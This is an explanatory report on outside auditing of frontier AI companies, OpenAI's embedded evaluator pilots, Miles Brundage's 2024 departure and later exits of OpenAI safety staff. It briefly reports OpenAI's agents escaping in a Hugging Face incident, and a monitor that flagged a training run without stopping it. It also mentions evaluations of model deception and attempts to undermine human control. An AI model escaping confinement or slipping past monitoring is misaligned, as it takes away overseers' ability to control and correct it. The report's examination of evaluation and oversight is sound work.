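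The value of an audit also depends on the standards behind it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that Enron had auditors, and that a fixed checklist can become a box-ticking exercise. Miranda Bogen, who previously worked on responsible AI at Meta, says that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors, which could inspect AI auditors' work and take away their accreditation. This idea has some support in the 2019 paper on cooperation, where Askell and colleagues noted that the US nuclear industry's self-regulation scheme is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can penalise nuclear companies.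 The new body would probably need legislation too, and until then the proposal relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

The most serious problem is that auditors need a company's permission to audit it. METR (2026) disclosed that its published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Evaluators who fear losing access may soften their criticism. Brundage and colleagues would address this with legal requirements for audits, standard contracts and perhaps payment by insurers or an industry-wide levy. They admit there is little evidence about which payment model works best.

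Outside evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the 2020 report as an intern on OpenAI's policy research team, later returned to the company. OpenAI fired her and two other safety researchers, Korbak and Balesni, in 2026. The three wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work with outsiders as they used to. This is their own account of a dispute with their employer, but they had worked closely on the subject, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

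### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four participants: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

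Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks inside OpenAI to examine how well the company's tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce isn't taking payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, but it can say which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

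Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months on whether models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Some of these terms match what *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. The evaluators see internal documents and unreleased models, board members get an unredacted report, and Apollo's four months meet the minimum length for AAL-2. But the assessments deal mainly with whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, while the paper recommends that audits also cover a company's security, protections against misuse and decision-making. It also calls for independent mediation when a company and its auditor disagree about access, whereas Transluce's disputes go to OpenAI's executives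 and the Foundation's committee. Together, the pilots come close to AAL-2 on one important risk but fall well short of an audit of the whole company.

Goodfire's role is different. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it looked much like contract work, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The paper recommends keeping such consulting strictly separate from auditing.

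Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of evaluators but said it didn't meet Altman's promise of "employee-level access". Many AI safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Full access could also make evaluators reluctant to criticise the staff they work alongside. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays start to see employees almost as friends. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend embedding auditors in companies as one way to monitor them continuously, as US regulators already do at nuclear plants and the most important banks. Those inspectors work for the government, so the companies can't remove them. OpenAI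 and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the terms.

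## Why Brundage left and what followed

Brundage decided that he could do more from outside OpenAI, and announced on 23 October 2024 that he would leave at the end of that week. He called the advisory post he was giving up "essentially my dream job". Two years later, OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work within the company.

### Three reasons for leaving

In his farewell essay, Brundage first cited limits on his time and on what he could publish. His job left no room for several research topics he thought important, and he expected some of that research to have more effect if it came from outside the industry. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication review policy and thought some limits were reasonable, but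 he wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much".

Brundage gave no example of a paper that OpenAI had blocked, so the essay is good evidence that review had become a burden for a senior researcher but weak evidence that the company was suppressing particular findings. It mentions one unfinished paper, on a framework that would replace the single threshold implied by "AGI" with a series of levels. He hoped to publish it with OpenAI soon.

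His second reason for leaving was that he thought bias was hard to avoid while working with the same people every day. He also thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake, so even his unbiased work was less useful while OpenAI employed him.

His third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to change, and he believed he could do more from outside the company to help the world get ready for AGI. He said he couldn't rank the three reasons.

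Brundage doesn't accuse OpenAI of being reckless in any of them, but he had reasons to be tactful and may have left out his harshest criticisms. He thanked Altman, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and its communications chief Hannah Wong for their input on drafts. OpenAI had also offered him funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones for whatever he did next, and had assured him that it wouldn't review his publications in return. He hadn't yet decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. Still, nothing in the essay suggests that Altman or Kwon asked for changes, and Brundage stated publicly that their company wasn't ready for AGI.

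### Not ready, but perhaps on track

In the most widely quoted part of his essay, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Brundage distinguished being ready for AGI from being on track to be ready in time. He didn't say whether OpenAI or the world was on track. He thought that depended on how the company's safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how difficult the technical problems were. He called recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

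Brundage called OpenAI unready but still recommended working there, because regulation settled very few of the decisions that frontier AI companies were making and a great deal therefore depended on who made them. He thought many people could do more good at OpenAI than almost anywhere else, especially in safety and security, or in product and research jobs where they could push for more caution. In his parting message, he urged colleagues to speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. He made a partial exception for his own field, policy research. Some of it is better done outside OpenAI, he wrote, and this is probably true more often than it is for safety work, though OpenAI still needed some people pushing for good policy from within.

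Safety researchers need access to the model, which usually only the company has, while policy researchers mostly need readers to believe their arguments, which is harder when their employer has billions of dollars at stake. But policy researchers also lose access to information when they leave. Brundage pointed out that people in frontier companies had understood for some time that a model could perform better if it did more computing while answering, not only during training. Public analysis of what this meant for policy had barely begun. He accepted that he would lose some of this access, but thought that enough was public to justify a sense of urgency.

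Brundage had also changed his mind about the value of forecasting AI progress. A few years earlier, he had told effective altruists, many of whom care a great deal about when AI will reach certain abilities, that forecasting might not be the best use of their time. He argued that governments should take many of the same steps whether powerful AI is five years away or twenty. By 2024 he had concluded that most policymakers don't act until they think a problem is urgent, as the ignored warnings about pandemics before COVID had shown. If AI really is urgent, somebody has to show it with measurements and credible projections. People often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from AI companies, so he thought he could do this work better as an outsider.

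He also wanted to argue for particular policies. He asked Congress to properly fund the US AI Safety Institute and the bureau that oversees exports of advanced chips. He called proposals to race rival countries to powerful AI "especially bad" because he thought a race would encourage companies to cut corners and would raise the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips.

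### Where the team's work went

Brundage wrote that, apart from the economists who were moving under Chatterji, the members of AGI Readiness would join other teams. He was arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building. He didn't say which projects or, as Fortune noted, where the other staff would go.

Brundage also doesn't explain in his essay who decided to break up the team, or why. OpenAI might have concluded that the team depended on him and couldn't continue without him. It might equally have planned the change already, which would have given him another reason to leave. OpenAI told reporters that it fully supported his decision to pursue policy research outside the industry and was grateful for his work. Companies say similar things about most senior people who leave on good terms, and OpenAI's statement doesn't explain the breakup either.

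Obsolete's *End of an Era* described Brundage as one of the last of OpenAI's old guard in safety and governance, and his departure as another sign that the company "as we knew it, is dead". Fortune compared his trouble with publishing to Altman's earlier criticism of Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised the company. The comparison is loose, because Toner was a director with an outside academic job who had already published her paper when Altman objected, while Brundage was an employee describing a review process he had helped design. In both cases, though, someone with a formal role at OpenAI ran into trouble over publishing on the subject they knew best.

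In online discussions among AI safety researchers, some people warned against treating the departure as a protest. They argued that leaving a company because you expect to be more effective elsewhere is different from leaving because you object to its safety policies. One participant replied that Brundage's harsh words about OpenAI since then made it fairly clear that his departure was connected to such objections, but admitted that this was partly guesswork. His later criticism, including his 2025 objection to OpenAI's account of GPT-2, shows that he has serious disagreements with the company, but not that he left because of them. He may have formed some of those views after October 2024, or held them all along and felt free to publish them only after leaving.

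### Rosie Campbell's farewell and testimony

Campbell, who had worked with Adler on dangerous capability evaluations, left soon after the team ended. She had joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for customers' use of its models, and later moved to Policy Research. In her farewell message, she wrote that after Brundage left and AGI Readiness ended, she could pursue the company's mission better elsewhere. She was glad that OpenAI had supported a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", including work on whether AI systems might have experiences, but could no longer see a place for it there. Changes over the previous year had unsettled her. She reminded her colleagues that the mission wasn't simply to build AGI, and that their approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

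Campbell described these events again on 7 May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her to testify in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, alleged that the two men had abandoned the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell told the jury that AGI Readiness had been particularly worried about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. When it dissolved the team, it gave the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought it would be hard to achieve the mission without that work.

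In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked her whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, like that provided by the company's deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission didn't necessarily. She also made two points that were awkward for Musk. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which reproduces part of a Business Insider report, she said xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She also said she had supported Altman's return after the board fired him in November 2023 because she thought OpenAI might otherwise fall apart.

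Campbell is more believable because she was willing to say things that hurt the side that called her. Her testimony also agrees with her farewell message, which she wrote about 18 months before she appeared in court. The message is the better source for dates. According to Piedmont Exedra, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the Superalignment team, but Fortune (2024) had reported that team's end on 17 May. Either the reporter compressed her answers or she conflated the two closures.

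OpenAI's witnesses described the company differently. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified that he hadn't seen the company put profit before safety. KTVU's *Live updates* reports his estimate that about 200 people worked on safety there, in teams dealing with safeguards, preparedness, model policy and investigations of misuse. Kolter and Campbell could both be right, because the teams Kolter listed mostly deal with the safety of OpenAI's own models, while Campbell was talking about wider questions, such as who should control advanced AI. A company can hire many more people to work on model safety while closing the team that worked on those wider questions.

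On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, so the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety or its mission. The judge had warned the lawyers not to let AI's dangers distract them from the case, but the subject kept coming up, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The trial is most useful for the sworn statements it produced, though the witnesses were answering questions that one side's lawyers chose.

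### The dispute over economic research

Events at OpenAI in 2025 are a better test of Brundage's complaint about publishing, because they involve the part of his old team that survived. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, citing four people familiar with the matter. At least two members of the economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

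Kwon, who had commented on Brundage's farewell essay a year earlier, replied in a memo to staff. He argued that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. Because it was also releasing the technology, he said, it should build solutions as well as publish research about problems. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and examined disruption as well as benefits.

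Kwon's argument is reasonable as a description of a company's duties, but it is less reassuring about research. If OpenAI's economists found that a new model would eliminate a certain kind of job, and had to wait for a remedy before publishing, workers and governments would lose time to prepare. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI had such a rule, and most of Wired's sources were anonymous. But Cunningham's complaint is close to the one Brundage had made more gently, and it came from a team that now worked under a chief economist rather than Brundage. Two similar complaints about different managers suggest that the cause was the company's position more than any one reviewer.

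### Mission Alignment and the departures of 2026

The other team named to take on AGI Readiness's work was Mission Alignment, which Altman had announced on 25 September 2024, about a month before Brundage left, to promote the goal of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed it and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist". Gizmodo described Mission Alignment as apparently the successor to Superalignment, but it could at least as reasonably be called the successor to AGI Readiness, since Brundage was handing projects to it. Nobody has published a list of those projects, so it isn't possible to say which ones OpenAI finished, moved again or dropped.

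Achiam had stayed loyal to OpenAI in public. That May he testified for the company, saying that his stake in it was worth more than $50 million and that he had once challenged Musk over a plan to race towards AGI. He resigned in July. Four days later, news broke that Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety teams, was also leaving. Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research related to mental health, had already left, about a year after Brundage.

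The team closures are stronger evidence of a retreat from safety than the resignations, because the company itself decided on them. Within two years OpenAI had ended Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, the three teams whose names referred to a future beyond its current products. The resignations may also have been part of such a retreat, but people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, and those who worked on a chatbot's effects on mental health had little to do with Brundage's subject. OpenAI also kept Heidecke's teams and put them under another vice-president, Mia Glaese.

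At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang and the two other safety researchers who later wrote to its oversight bodies. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr quotes the company as saying that they had broken its rules on access to sensitive information and destroyed the trust that its work requires. Achiam, by then a former employee, answered that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that it mattered a great deal what kind of information they had mishandled. OpenAI hadn't disclosed this, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an ordinary security breach or an attempt to raise the alarm.

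### David Robinson's resignation

A day or so after that news broke, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had left OpenAI. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports, known as system cards, for 12 frontier model releases. Brundage's group had driven the first few system cards, and OpenAI was still producing them two years after the group ended. Robinson doesn't appear to have worked for Brundage, though Brundage thanked a David Robinson for comments on his farewell essay.

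Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment. The Express Tribune headlined its 2026 report *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. According to a Chinese summary of his essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he argued that relying on finding problems in use will produce failures from time to time, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more powerful. He cited the escape of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. The company tightened its safeguards afterwards, but they soon failed again when a monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run without stopping it. Staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours later.

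He thought a frontier lab should operate like a nuclear plant or a busy airport, with several layers of protection, so that one person pressing the wrong button couldn't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. He wanted companies to learn from those industries and, before building much stronger models, to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He wrote that his colleagues were always sprinting and had little chance to consider large changes. He concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

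Some unimpressed readers commented online that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. The request is fair, but the financial incentive mostly discourages criticism. A former employee who still holds shares loses money if his criticism damages the company, and one who has sold them has little to gain or lose by speaking. A better reason for caution is that Robinson had a close view of the safety reports and the framework but a more distant one of the board's decisions.

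In 2024 Brundage advised people who cared about safety to join OpenAI and improve its culture. Robinson had almost exactly the job Brundage recommended, and he came to believe that people in such jobs couldn't change the company enough. That conclusion is closer to Brundage's decision to leave than to his advice to those who stayed.
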